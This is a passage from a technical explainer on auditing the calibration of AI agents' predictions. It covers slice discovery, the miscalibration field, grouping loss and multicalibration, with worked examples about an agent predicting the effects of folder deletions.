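An exhaustive search is guaranteed to find the group with the highest score, but that group may not reflect a real problem. To test this, Chung and colleagues planted slices by choosing random groups and flipping each correct answer in them with 50% probability. They then measured how well the rows in the reported groups matched those in the planted ones. Slice Finder's search did better than a decision tree, which divides the data into groups that can't overlap and so finds at most one of two overlapping slices. Clustering similar rows did much worse than either. On real data, the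 clusters had effect sizes that were around zero and sometimes negative, because similar rows don't necessarily share a failure.

### Searching learned representations

Attribute search can't find a group that no column describes. Free text, screenshots and long logs need another approach, which usually starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input so that similar inputs get similar lists.

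Domino works in three steps. It first embeds each input with a model trained on pairs of inputs and text, so that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" get similar embeddings. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if each row came from one of several hidden slices. Each slice has a typical location and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of correct answers and a typical mix of predictions. The fit makes the observed rows as likely as possible, where a row's likelihood is the sum, over slices, of

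P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(correct answer | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ.

The exponent γ sets how much weight errors have in the clustering. At zero, the method clusters inputs only by similarity. As γ rises, each slice contains more of a single kind of error, such as false alarms, but its members may have less in common. *AIA²* (2026) gives the same reason for combining the two signals: clusters based on content don't reflect how the model behaves, while clusters based on its outputs mix unrelated inputs.

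Domino names the slices in its last step. It averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, which leaves whatever distinguishes the slice from that class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest ones.

MCSD, the method that Yu and colleagues developed, makes coherence part of what it optimises. It links each row to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and looks for a set of rows that have high losses and many links to each other. Yu and colleagues call this density of links manifold compactness. The idea is that data lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space, and that following links between neighbours measures similarity along the surface better than a straight line does. Each row i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method maximises

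Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ,

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if row j is among the nearest neighbours of row i and 0 otherwise. λ sets the importance of compactness, and a cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice. To find another slice, the auditor removes the first one and runs the method again. MCSD needs only a loss for each row, so it also works when a prediction is not a choice among classes. Yu and colleagues used it on a system that locates objects in driving scenes, where the slices it found for pedestrians and traffic lights both consisted of night-time images.

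### How often the methods find planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each test contains one of three kinds of planted slice: a rare subclass, a group that breaks a correlation the model relies on, or a group with many wrong labels. A method succeeds if one of its groups consists mostly of the planted slice. Domino succeeded in 36% of the tests, and earlier methods in no more than 23%. On photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the kind of slice.

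The usual measure is precision at 10, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. Yu and colleagues used the 886 publicly available tests to compare MCSD with earlier methods, including Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of high loss.

| Planted slice | Spotlight | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | 28.7% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Broken correlation | 32.3% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
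| Wrong labels | 43.2% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

MCSD also had the best manifold compactness, but that is weak evidence in its favour because MCSD maximises compactness. The precision figures are more convincing, since they depend on labels that MCSD did not use.

A group's ten most typical members can misrepresent the whole group. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also measured what share of the whole group belonged to the known slice. On Waterbirds, with an ordinary image classifier, Domino's precision at 10 was 53%, but only 5% of the members of its matching groups belonged to the known slices. Someone who looked only at the top ten would think the group mostly showed birds on the wrong background, although nearly all of its images showed something else. An auditor should therefore read randomly chosen members as well as the most typical ones.

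Eyuboglu and colleagues also found that, on photographs, embeddings taken from the classifier being tested gave a precision at 10 almost 15 points lower than embeddings from large models trained separately. This makes sense, because a model that does not use a feature may not represent it internally. The gap was much smaller for broken correlations, where the model does use the relevant feature. For those slices, a simple method that groups rows by correct answer and prediction beat Domino's mixture model, so a table of predicted against actual effects is worth making before trying anything more elaborate.

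### Text, and a few labels from people

Most of this evidence comes from images, where an embedding can capture a background or a hair colour. In text, similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar mistake. The requests "delete the folder and its contents" and "delete the folder but keep its contents" may have almost the same embedding.

Embedding methods can still find failures in text. Yu and colleagues applied MCSD to a classifier that caught 61.2% of toxic online comments. The classifier caught 25.2% of those in the slice MCSD found, compared with 56.1% in the slice Domino found. They gave ChatGPT ten comments from the MCSD slice and ten from all toxic comments, and asked for the main difference. Its answer, which they checked, suggests the classifier missed toxic comments that defended minority groups.

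In 2023, Hua, Jin and colleagues published *Discover, Explain, Improve*, a benchmark for this kind of work. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) write in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* that it uses slice discovery without slice labels to find error-prone examples, which then guide further labelling to train a more accurate classifier.

Zhang and colleagues ask people to label whether an example belongs to a slice. In their method, active slice discovery, the program uses each answer to choose the next example, up to a fixed number of labels. Someone reviewing an agent's failures might start with a deletion that broke a colleague's links, then judge whether other failures involve the same mistake.

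They tested this on toxic comments represented by the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Some tests used the raw activations, and others used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a longer list of mostly zeros. These are the best results for a slice labelled "disagree."

| Features | Slice classifier | Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Small neural network | 250 of 12,504 | 85.8% |
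| Raw activations | Linear | 3,500 | 81.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Small neural network | 1,460 of 12,416 | 82.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Linear | 1,000 | 83.0% |

The best result needed only 2% of the available labels, though the neural network required careful tuning. For the linear classifier, the sparse features raised accuracy by two points and cut the number of labels by more than two thirds. Labeling the examples the classifier was least sure of worked better than labeling random or deliberately varied ones. Some slices also needed more labels than others. A few hundred were enough for comments about women or Christians, which share vocabulary, but for "disagree" and "sad", fewer than 1,000 brought little improvement in some tests.

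These savings are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues report the highest test accuracy for each set-up. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice, since a program that always answers "no" will usually be right when the slice is small. And because the slices were already defined, the experiment shows how efficiently a program can learn the boundary of a known slice but doesn't test whether it can come up with a new one.

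### Choices for an agent auditor

An auditor of an agent has to decide which text to embed, and each choice groups different rows together.

| Text embedded | What it groups | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tasks with similar goals | Differences between steps of the same task |
| State before the action | Similar environments | A small detail in a long log |
| Action | Similar commands and arguments | Identical commands with different effects |
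| Predicted effect | Similar forecasts | Whatever the forecasts leave out |

For consequence predictions, a reasonable starting point is to embed the action with a short description of the objects it acts on. The action alone can't distinguish a folder that other documents link to from one that nobody uses. Embedding the entire state can obscure this difference, because the number of links may be a single line among thousands. In *Taxi*, a system for analysing large collections of agent runs, Dar (2026) notes that long blocks of code in a step can interfere with clustering in this way. A separate search on the predicted effect can show whether a stock forecast, such as "nothing else changes," fails in particular settings. If the slice will be used to trigger warnings, the embedding should exclude the observed effect.

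Domino's mixture model also needs a small set of possible answers. The 82 outcomes in MLE-World would work as they are. For file actions, an auditor could label both the predicted and the actual effect as "no change," "named objects only" or "other objects too." A slice where the prediction is usually "named objects only" and the actual effect is usually "other objects too" would then contain the broken links.

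The number of slices to request depends on how much data there is. Requesting too few merges unrelated failures, while requesting too many leaves each slice with too few rows to measure. With 1,000 graded predictions and a minimum of 30 per slice, at most 33 slices can qualify, and fewer is better because real slices vary in size. Dar suggests roughly 8 to 30 top-level clusters of agent steps, adjusted by splitting mixed clusters and merging near-duplicates. For most of the methods they compared, Konforti and colleagues set the number between 2 and 20 using a standard measure of cluster separation. When ranking slices to read, they favour those whose members lie close together and share the same wrong prediction, and penalise very small ones.

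Recorded attributes work better than embeddings when the relevant property is exact, such as a permission, a version number or a count of links. Much of what agents write is also highly regular, and Dar recommends plain text patterns for tool names, the form of arguments and recurring error messages, because patterns identify these exactly and embeddings only approximate them. Slices defined by attributes are also easy to turn into rules. Embeddings are more useful when nobody knows what to record. For instance, an embedding search might group several failed deletions, and a reviewer might notice that other documents linked to all of the folders. The auditor can then add the number of links as a column and rerun the attribute search.

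Some tools for agents group only the failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 10 benchmarks, collected 1,244 explained failures and grouped them by cause into 536 descriptions, about one for every two failures. These descriptions are a useful starting point, but identifying a high-error slice also requires counting the successes that fit each description. For example, if an agent failed at five deletions in linked folders, its error rate there is 50% if it handled another five correctly, but about 1% if it handled another 500 correctly. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats all slice discovery results as candidates that need to be checked on data not used to propose them.

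### Why high error is the wrong target for silent failures

In the running example of 10,000 predictions, ranking the slices by error rate, overconfidence, or errors at high confidence gives the same order: spillover, named-object, read-only. A search for high error would find the silent failure, but only because the confidence never varies.

The orders differ once spillover actions have their correct confidence of 0.40 and nothing else changes. Overconfidence here is the negative of the average residual.

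| Slice | Error rate | Average squared error | Overconfidence | Error rate at confidence 0.70 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 5% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 5% |
| Named-object | 20% | 0.17 | +0.10 | 20% |
| Spillover | 60% | 0.24 | 0.00 | No predictions |

Ranking by error rate still puts spillover actions first, although they no longer fail silently. Ranking by either overconfidence or high-confidence error puts named-object actions first, which are the ones that now go through with too much confidence.

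A loss that takes confidence into account has the same problem. Average squared error also ranks spillover actions first. So does log loss, which Chung and colleagues used, at 0.67 for spillover actions and 0.54 for named-object actions. Both losses include outcome noise, which is greater when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. A hard but well-calibrated slice can therefore have a higher loss than an easier, overconfident one.

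The simplest fix is to remove every prediction below the operator's threshold, which drops the spillover actions, and search the rest for high error. The auditor can also keep all the rows and set the loss to 1 for a confident error (a wrong prediction at or above the threshold) and 0 for everything else. With α at 0.95, this loss lowers SliceLine's score for spillover actions from 3.80 to −1.90 and raises the score for named-object actions from 0.67 to 1.48. Read-only actions are so common that they have the most confident errors (400, against 300 for named-object actions), so the auditor should rank groups by their rate of confident errors rather than the count.

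Slice Finder can use overconfidence itself as the loss, because an effect size works for both positive and negative values. SliceLine can't, because its pruning assumes that no loss is negative. In the original example, confidence minus outcome adds up to −400 over the read-only actions, +150 over the named-object actions and +250 over the spillover actions, for a total of zero. SliceLine's score would divide by that zero, and its pruning rule would set an upper bound of zero on every slice's total, although the spillover slice's total is 250. Methods built for signed residuals avoid this cancellation.

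## Searching for groups with misplaced confidence

Searching only confident predictions excludes errors that a low-confidence warning would catch, but someone still has to check the remaining predictions for errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed the first algorithm for choosing which predictions to check. It relies on the assumptions that confident errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters.

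The algorithm considers every prediction of one chosen class with confidence above a threshold (0.65 in the experiments). It can use only a fixed number of labels.

1. List short combinations of feature values that occur often, such as "deletion, shared folder".
2. Give each combination a cost. The cost is low if its rows have similar features and similar confidences, if they differ from the rows of other combinations, and if the description is short.
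3. Pick the combination that covers the most new rows per unit of cost, and repeat until every row belongs to a group.
4. Grade one random row from each group.
5. After that, always grade a random row from the group with the highest total of average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for groups with few labels.

The last two steps are a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines. A gambler has to divide plays between machines that have paid well and machines that are almost untried. The reward for a label is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, minus 0.2 times the label's cost on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is therefore 0.8 for a confident error on the longest text and -0.2 for a correct prediction on it.

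Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that each option's average reward stays the same, but a group can run out of errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give less weight to old labels as a group empties. A label obtained when 40 rows were left counts half as much once 20 are left.

The researchers tested the method on three text datasets and one set of cat and dog photographs. The confident errors were concentrated in few groups. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly errors are spread, was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. Given the same groups, the researchers' bandit lost less reward than its competitors on three of the four datasets, and an existing algorithm did slightly better on the fourth. On the photographs, the whole procedure also beat grading at random, grading the least confident predictions first and grading the images least like the training data. The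 conditions were favourable because the researchers had created the blind spots in three of the datasets by removing whole subgroups from the training data.

The reward counts confident errors whether or not the confidence was too high. An auditor could fix this by using confidence minus outcome as the reward, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. For two groups with a 30% error rate, that reward would average 0 if the confidence was 0.70 and 0.29 if it was 0.99.

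Confident errors are hard to find without grading the model's answers. *False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) found that confident errors in three open-weight models were not systematically more fragile than confident correct answers, so checking whether small disturbances change an answer may not reveal them.

### The miscalibration field

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar search for misplaced confidence directly, using records that already have outcomes. They define the miscalibration field, which gives the expected residual for each input x:

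δ(x) = average of (outcome − confidence) for inputs like x.

If two inputs share a confidence of 0.80 but have true chances of 0.60 and 1.00, the field is −0.20 at the first and +0.20 at the second.

Nobody can observe the field, because each input usually appears once and a single residual is mostly noise. The method therefore averages the residuals of similar inputs. It places each input at a point in a space, called the representation, and computes

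local average at x = Σ (weight × residual) / Σ weight, with weight = exp(−distance² / σ²).

Statisticians call this a kernel average. A row at the same point has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards zero with distance. The parameter σ sets how quickly it falls.

The average is only useful if neighbouring rows have similar miscalibration. If a neighbourhood contains equal numbers of inputs with fields of +0.30 and −0.30, the local average is about zero and both problems disappear. If the representation puts the two kinds in different places, the local averages are +0.30 and −0.30. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network to find a representation of the second kind. Its input is the language model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, and its training maximises

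average of (local average)² − λ × average of max(0, m_min − m)².

The first part is zero when opposite residuals cancel everywhere and grows as they separate. Squaring makes overconfidence and underconfidence count equally.

The second part is a penalty that prevents the network from inflating the first part by moving every row far from all the others. Each local average would then equal the row's own residual, and the first part would equal the Brier score. For perfectly calibrated predictions at 0.90, that score is 0.09, although the true field is zero everywhere. The penalty depends on m, the sum of the weights around a row, which is roughly its number of close neighbours. It applies whenever m is below a minimum, set to 20 in the experiments.

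To choose σ and λ, they add the local averages to the confidences of held-out rows and keep the values that give the lowest Brier score. This doesn't require knowing the true field.

### Six deletions worked by hand

Suppose an agent deletes six folders, and the representation has one dimension, the number of documents that link to the folder. With σ = 1, rows whose link counts differ by one have a weight of 0.368, rows that differ by two have 0.018, and rows that differ by four or more have almost none.

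| Links | Confidence | Outcome | Residual | Local average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.44 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 1 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.51 |

For the folder with seven links, the calculation is

(0.30 − 0.368 × 0.70 − 0.368 × 0.80) / (1 + 0.368 + 0.368) = −0.252 / 1.736 = −0.15.

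The agent was right about this folder, but the local average is negative because it was wrong about the two most similar ones.

The six residuals add up to zero, so the agent looks calibrated on average. A representation that put all six folders at the same point would make the local averages and the score zero. Using the number of links as the representation gives a score of 0.158. Moving every row far from the others would give the highest score, 0.283, because the lucky prediction at seven links would count as evidence of underconfidence. A minimum m of 1.3 would rule that out, because every isolated row has an m of 1, while the rows in the table have at least 1.39.

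A real audit needs far more than six records. It also computes the local average for a new prediction only from training rows, so that prediction's own outcome can't affect the estimate.

### Evidence from synthetic data and language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested the method on 10,000 artificial records in three clusters, one overconfident, one calibrated and one underconfident. Where the confidence was 0.50, for example, the true chances in the three clusters were 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, respectively. The ordinary calibration plot looked nearly perfect. The method was not given the clusters, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field on held-out records.

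In a second test, the field rose and fell in waves. The estimates were good unless the waves were both shallow and closely spaced. A simpler approach, training a network to predict each residual directly, failed on closely spaced waves even when they were steep. Single residuals are very noisy, and averaging over neighbours removes much of the noise.

They then applied the method to twelve base models, which are language models without the later training that turns them into assistants. They used four datasets, which made 48 pairs of model and dataset. Three datasets contained multiple-choice exam questions, and the task in the fourth, HH-RLHF, was to pick which of two responses a person had preferred. For each pair, they defined an overconfident slice, where the local average was below −0.05, and an underconfident slice, where it was above +0.05. They measured calibration error on held-out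 data with a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins.

In 18 of the 48 pairs, the worse slice's calibration error was at least 0.06 higher than the overall calibration error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that this slice contained 41% of the test examples on average, but their figures for the individual pairs average about 26% and range from 0.7% to 48%. Most of these slices are therefore large, though the smallest contains only about eight questions, too few to measure calibration error. Changing the cutoff from 0.05 to values between 0.01 and 0.15 gave between 14 and 20 such pairs.

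A search that picks the worst slice can find a bad one by chance, so they repeated the whole procedure 20 times on each of six pairs with the training and validation outcomes shuffled. They also reran it on the real outcomes with different random seeds. The gap in the table is the worse slice's calibration error minus the overall calibration error, and the last column shows how closely the estimated fields from different seeds agreed.

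| Dataset and model | Gap, real outcomes | Average gap, shuffled outcomes | Correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 | 0.96 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.87 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.95 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.84 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.81 |

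The real gap was clearly larger in all six pairs, which is good evidence that the slices are not just noise. But the shuffled gap for Qwen3-8B is above 0.06, so a gap of that size is not convincing without its own shuffled comparison, which 42 of the pairs lack. The shuffling may also create some structure because it leaves the confidences in place, so any row at 0.90 then tends to look overconfident and any row at 0.10 underconfident. Shuffling outcomes only among rows with similar confidence would be a cleaner test.

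Runs with different seeds gave the same direction of miscalibration for 79% to 91% of inputs. The broad regions are therefore reproducible, but an auditor shouldn't rely on the direction for a single input near a boundary.

When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar averaged residuals over neighbours in the model's original activations, they mostly saw general overconfidence, and the worse slice's calibration error exceeded the overall error in 58% of pairs. Training the representation raised this to 80%. The original activations group inputs largely by subject, but a model can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others within the same subject. For Qwen3-8B on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro, each discovered region contained a mixture of subjects, so checking calibration subject by subject would not have recovered the regions.

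### Using the field to correct confidence

The estimated field can also correct individual confidences. Simply adding it can produce impossible values. For example, a confidence of 0.40 with a local average of −0.51 would become −0.11. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead move the confidence part of the way towards 0 or 1:

- if the local average d is negative, corrected confidence = s × (1 − tanh(α|d|));
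- otherwise, corrected confidence = s + (1 − s) × tanh(α|d|).

Here s is the original confidence, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. They choose α on held-out data. With α = 1, the confidence of 0.40 becomes 0.21.

They compared local correction with two standard forms of recalibration. Isotonic regression fits a curve from confidence to observed accuracy that never decreases, and temperature scaling makes all confidences more or less extreme by a single fitted factor. Both improved calibration over the whole dataset. Within the discovered regions, their effects were less consistent, and they often worsened calibration on inputs that were already well calibrated. Local correction reduced the error in both the overconfident and underconfident regions without harming the well-calibrated one. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst slice was largest where the field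 varied most.

This is expected, since the two standard methods use only the score. But the comparison favours local correction, because the same field defines the regions and supplies the correction. A fairer test would also compare the methods on groups that someone else defined.

Confidence can also be corrected within groups without a continuous field. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, fitted a separate isotonic curve in each learned group. Dey and colleagues point out that the system then needs the features that define the groups every time it makes a prediction. The field likewise needs the model's activations each time.

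### Estimating how much miscalibration is hidden

Before searching for particular groups with misplaced confidence, an auditor may want to know whether any exist. The auditor can check by estimating grouping loss, a single number that measures the error from giving the same confidence to predictions with different true chances of being correct.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues sort predictions into bins by confidence. Within each bin, a decision tree fitted on half the data divides the inputs into regions with different accuracies, and the other half provides the accuracy of each region. The estimate for a bin is

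Σ (region's share of the bin) × (region's accuracy − bin's accuracy)².

Suppose a bin has an accuracy of 0.70 and splits into two regions of 50 rows each, with accuracies of 0.60 and 0.80. The sum is 0.010. Some of that is probably chance, because two regions that each have a true accuracy of 0.70 would give 0.0021 on average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise, which leaves about 0.008. They also subtract the differences that arise only because a bin mixes predictions with different confidences. In simulations, the estimated loss was substantially too high when both corrections were left out.

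The result is a lower bound because it omits differences within regions. A high estimate shows that hidden structure exists, but a low one could mean either that there is none or that the tree split the data in the wrong places.

A high estimate doesn't identify the group. The same 0.010 could come from shared folders, long tasks or a new version of a tool. The tree's regions don't necessarily help, because Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit the tree to a network's internal activations, where a region might be "activation 212 above 0.4". They had to look at the images to guess that the regions reflected a picture's realism or the kind of rendition.

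*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) narrows this gap with estimators that approach the true grouping loss as the data grow, rather than only a lower bound. The estimators also work locally, so they can identify subgroups with systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. If the auditor fits the regions to recorded attributes instead of activations, the groups also have readable descriptions.

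The average of the squared miscalibration field, δ(x)², equals grouping loss plus mapping error, which ordinary recalibration can remove. In the running example of 10,000 predictions, mapping error is zero, so this average equals the grouping loss of 0.016. By maximising the squared local averages, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar in effect search for the representation that reveals the most of this error.

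The two lines of work reached different results for larger models. Melo and colleagues found substantial grouping loss in language models answering questions, but less in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that, in several model families, the field varied more in larger models. They studied only base models, used different questions, and measured the spread of an estimated field rather than grouping loss, so both findings could be right. Neither finding justifies assuming that a larger agent has fewer hidden slices.

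### Adapting the method to predicted action effects

Nobody has published a miscalibration field for an agent, and an auditor would need to make several changes to the method to build one. The method needs an outcome of 0 or 1, but a predicted effect can be partly right. The evidence for the method also comes from questions with a fixed set of answers.

1. Split each prediction into claims that are either true or false, such as "twelve files disappear" and "nothing else changes". Each claim needs its own confidence and its own field, since an agent may be reliable about the first and overconfident about the second.
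2. Represent each row with information available before the action. If the world model's activations are accessible, the natural choice is the activations at the end of an input that contains the state, the action and the claim. Otherwise, the auditor can combine a text embedding with recorded attributes such as the number of links.
3. Keep all rows from one task in the same split, and leave a task's own rows out when averaging over neighbours. Dey and colleagues make the same point about several answers to one prompt, which often share mistakes. If rows from one task are neighbours, a single misunderstanding can look like a region of overconfidence.
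4. Train the representation and estimate the field, then keep the held-out predictions that have both a clearly negative local average and a confidence above the operator's threshold. These are the candidates for silent failures.
5. Describe the candidates by fitting a shallow decision tree to the local averages, using only recorded attributes. This might return "deletions in folders with more than five links".

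The last step is needed because the field shows where confidence is wrong but not why. If the tree produces no good description, that suggests the records lack the relevant attribute.

Rare slices are the hardest to find. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained on batches of 1,024 rows, so a minimum m of 20 requires the equivalent of about 2% of a batch as close neighbours. A slice with 0.1% of the data would have about one row per batch, and the penalty would push that row towards others outside the slice, whose residuals could hide its own. Lowering the minimum would help but also let in more noise.

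A better remedy is to remove harmless actions before training. Without the 8,000 read-only actions in the running example, spillover actions make up 25% of the rows instead of 5%. But only 2,000 rows remain, and the smallest dataset in the language-model study had about 12,000. The auditor would probably need to collect more state-changing actions, and could use the bandit algorithm with the modified reward to decide which ones to grade. That algorithm selects more rows where it has already found overconfidence, so the auditor should also grade a random sample to measure how large the problem is.

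## Auditing calibration over many overlapping groups

An auditor can define a large collection of groups in advance and check whether confidence is calibrated in each one. The groups may overlap, and there may be thousands of them, such as every combination of up to four attributes. A search over the miscalibration field, by contrast, produces groups only at the end, when someone describes the regions it found.

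Auditing calibration over many overlapping groups comes from research on fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's actual repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but the lender turns away members who would have repaid. The paper proposes requiring calibration in every sufficiently large group that a simple rule can identify.

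### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A system is multiaccurate for a collection of groups if, for every group G in the collection,

|average residual in G| ≤ α,

where α is a tolerance the auditor chooses. It is multicalibrated if the same holds at every confidence value v:

|average residual among predictions in G with confidence v| ≤ α.

Multicalibration is a stronger condition than multiaccuracy. The earlier group was split evenly between confidences of 0.95 and 0.65, with 80% accuracy at both. Its average residual is zero, so it passes a multiaccuracy check at any tolerance. It fails a multicalibration check at α = 0.10 because its residual is −0.15 at confidence 0.95 and +0.15 at confidence 0.65.

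Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use a definition that covers both conditions. The violation is the largest value, over all choices of g and w, of

|average of g(input) × w(confidence) × residual|.

Here g is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, and w is 1 inside a range of confidences and 0 outside it. Setting w to 1 everywhere gives multiaccuracy, and setting g to 1 everywhere gives an ordinary binned calibration check.

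Calibration on a few separate groups is much weaker than calibration on many overlapping ones, because errors can still cancel inside each group. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found this cancellation in a confidence score that they had already calibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers with a confidence of 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, average confidence was 75.6% and accuracy was only 50.0%. For the other answers, average confidence was 76.4% and accuracy was 90.6%.

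### How group size enters the tolerance

No audit can cover every conceivable group. If each prediction were its own group, only a system that predicted every true chance of success exactly would pass, and no realistic number of records could confirm that its predictions were exact. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore leave out groups below a minimum share of the data, as well as confidence levels that contain very few of a group's members. With a tolerance of 0.1 and ten levels, a group of 500 records is checked only at levels that contain at least five of its records, so fewer than 50 records go unchecked.

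Researchers also measure the violation in different ways. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the gap within the group. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, average over all the data, which multiplies the gap by the group's share of the data. Futami and Ishida do the same. Fedorova and colleagues multiply the squared gap by that share. The table applies all three measures to the running example of 10,000 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.90.

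| Measure of the violation | Read-only | Named-object | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share × gap | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Share × squared gap | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0.0125 |

With a tolerance of 0.03 on the second measure, the spillover slice passes even though its predictions are overconfident by 50 points, while the read-only slice fails because its predictions are slightly too cautious. An auditor looking for silent failures should therefore set a tolerance on the gap itself and a minimum group size. The phrase "multicalibrated to within 0.03" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which measure it refers to.

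### The audit-and-patch loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds and removes violations. The version Fedorova and colleagues describe always removes the largest violation first.

1. For every group and confidence level, compute the share of all predictions that fall in both, multiplied by the squared gap between confidence and accuracy.
2. Take the combination with the highest value and replace the confidence of its predictions with their accuracy.
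3. Recompute everything and repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

Each replacement, or patch, lowers the squared error by a predictable amount, so the loop must stop. If a patch covers a share p of all predictions, and the covered predictions have confidence v and accuracy u, their average squared error is (v − u)² + u(1 − u) before the patch and u(1 − u) after it. The overall squared error therefore falls by p(v − u)², the value computed in the first step.

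Squared error can't go below zero, so the number of patches is limited. If every patch covers at least 1% of the predictions and closes a gap of at least 0.10, each one reduces squared error by at least 0.0001. The running example starts at 0.090, so it allows at most 900 patches. The true limit is lower because no patch can remove outcome noise. If action type is the only recorded information, noise accounts for 0.074 of the error, which leaves 0.016 to remove and allows at most 160 patches.

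With the three action types as the groups and a tolerance close to zero, the loop needs only three.

| Patch | Confidence | Reduction in squared error | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | 0.90 → 0.40 | 0.05 × 0.50² = 0.0125 | 0.0775 |
| Read-only | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.80 × 0.05² = 0.0020 | 0.0755 |
| Named-object | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.15 × 0.10² = 0.0015 | 0.0740 |

The reductions add up to 0.016, the whole grouping loss. For an audit, the list of patches is the useful output, since it shows each group and the size of its gap even if no one deploys the corrected confidences. The order needs care, because a slice with the same gap as the spillover slice but one tenth its size would rank below the mild underconfidence on read-only actions.

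These three groups don't overlap, so a single pass is enough. When groups overlap, patching one can create a violation in another. In the earlier example of deletions and shared folders, both groups of 1,000 looked calibrated at 0.90, but only 30 of the 100 predictions in their intersection were correct. If the collection includes that intersection, the loop lowers the confidence there to 0.30. The other 900 deletions still have a confidence of 0.90, but 870 of those predictions are correct, so they are now visibly underconfident, as are the other 900 actions in shared folders. Two more patches raise both sets to 0.967.

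### Patching from limited records

In practice, the auditor knows only the accuracy in a sample. If the sample accuracy differs from the true accuracy by e, the patch lowers the true squared error by the slice's share times (gap² − e²), so it helps only when the sampling error is smaller than the gap. For the spillover slice, 25 records are ample, because e² averages about 0.01 and the squared gap is 0.25. For the read-only slice, a patch based on ten records would increase the error on average, because e² would average 0.0048 and the squared gap is only 0.0025.

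Reusing the same records in every round makes later checks depend on the results of earlier ones, because each patch changes which predictions share a confidence value. The predictions will then look better calibrated on those records than on new ones. Drawing fresh records for each round avoids this but uses up the available data quickly.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit what the loop can learn from the records. The program submits a group's current average confidence. If this is close to the observed accuracy, the program receives only confirmation that it is close enough. Otherwise, the program receives an estimate of the accuracy with random noise added.

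Under their guarantees, the number of records sufficient for multiaccuracy grows with 1/α², so halving the tolerance α quadruples it. For multicalibration, the stronger condition, the number grows with 1/α^5.5, so halving α multiplies it by about 45. These are worst-case bounds, and real audits may need far fewer records. The number of groups matters much less because the bounds depend only on its logarithm, which doubles when going from 100 groups to 10,000.

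### Training a model to find the violations

An auditor cannot check every group in turn when there are too many groups or when nobody has listed them. Kim and colleagues instead treat the audit as a learning problem.

1. Split the records into two parts, keeping all rows from one task together.
2. On the first part, train a simple model to predict overconfidence (confidence minus outcome) from the recorded attributes.
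3. On the second part, multiply each predicted overconfidence by the actual one and take the average.

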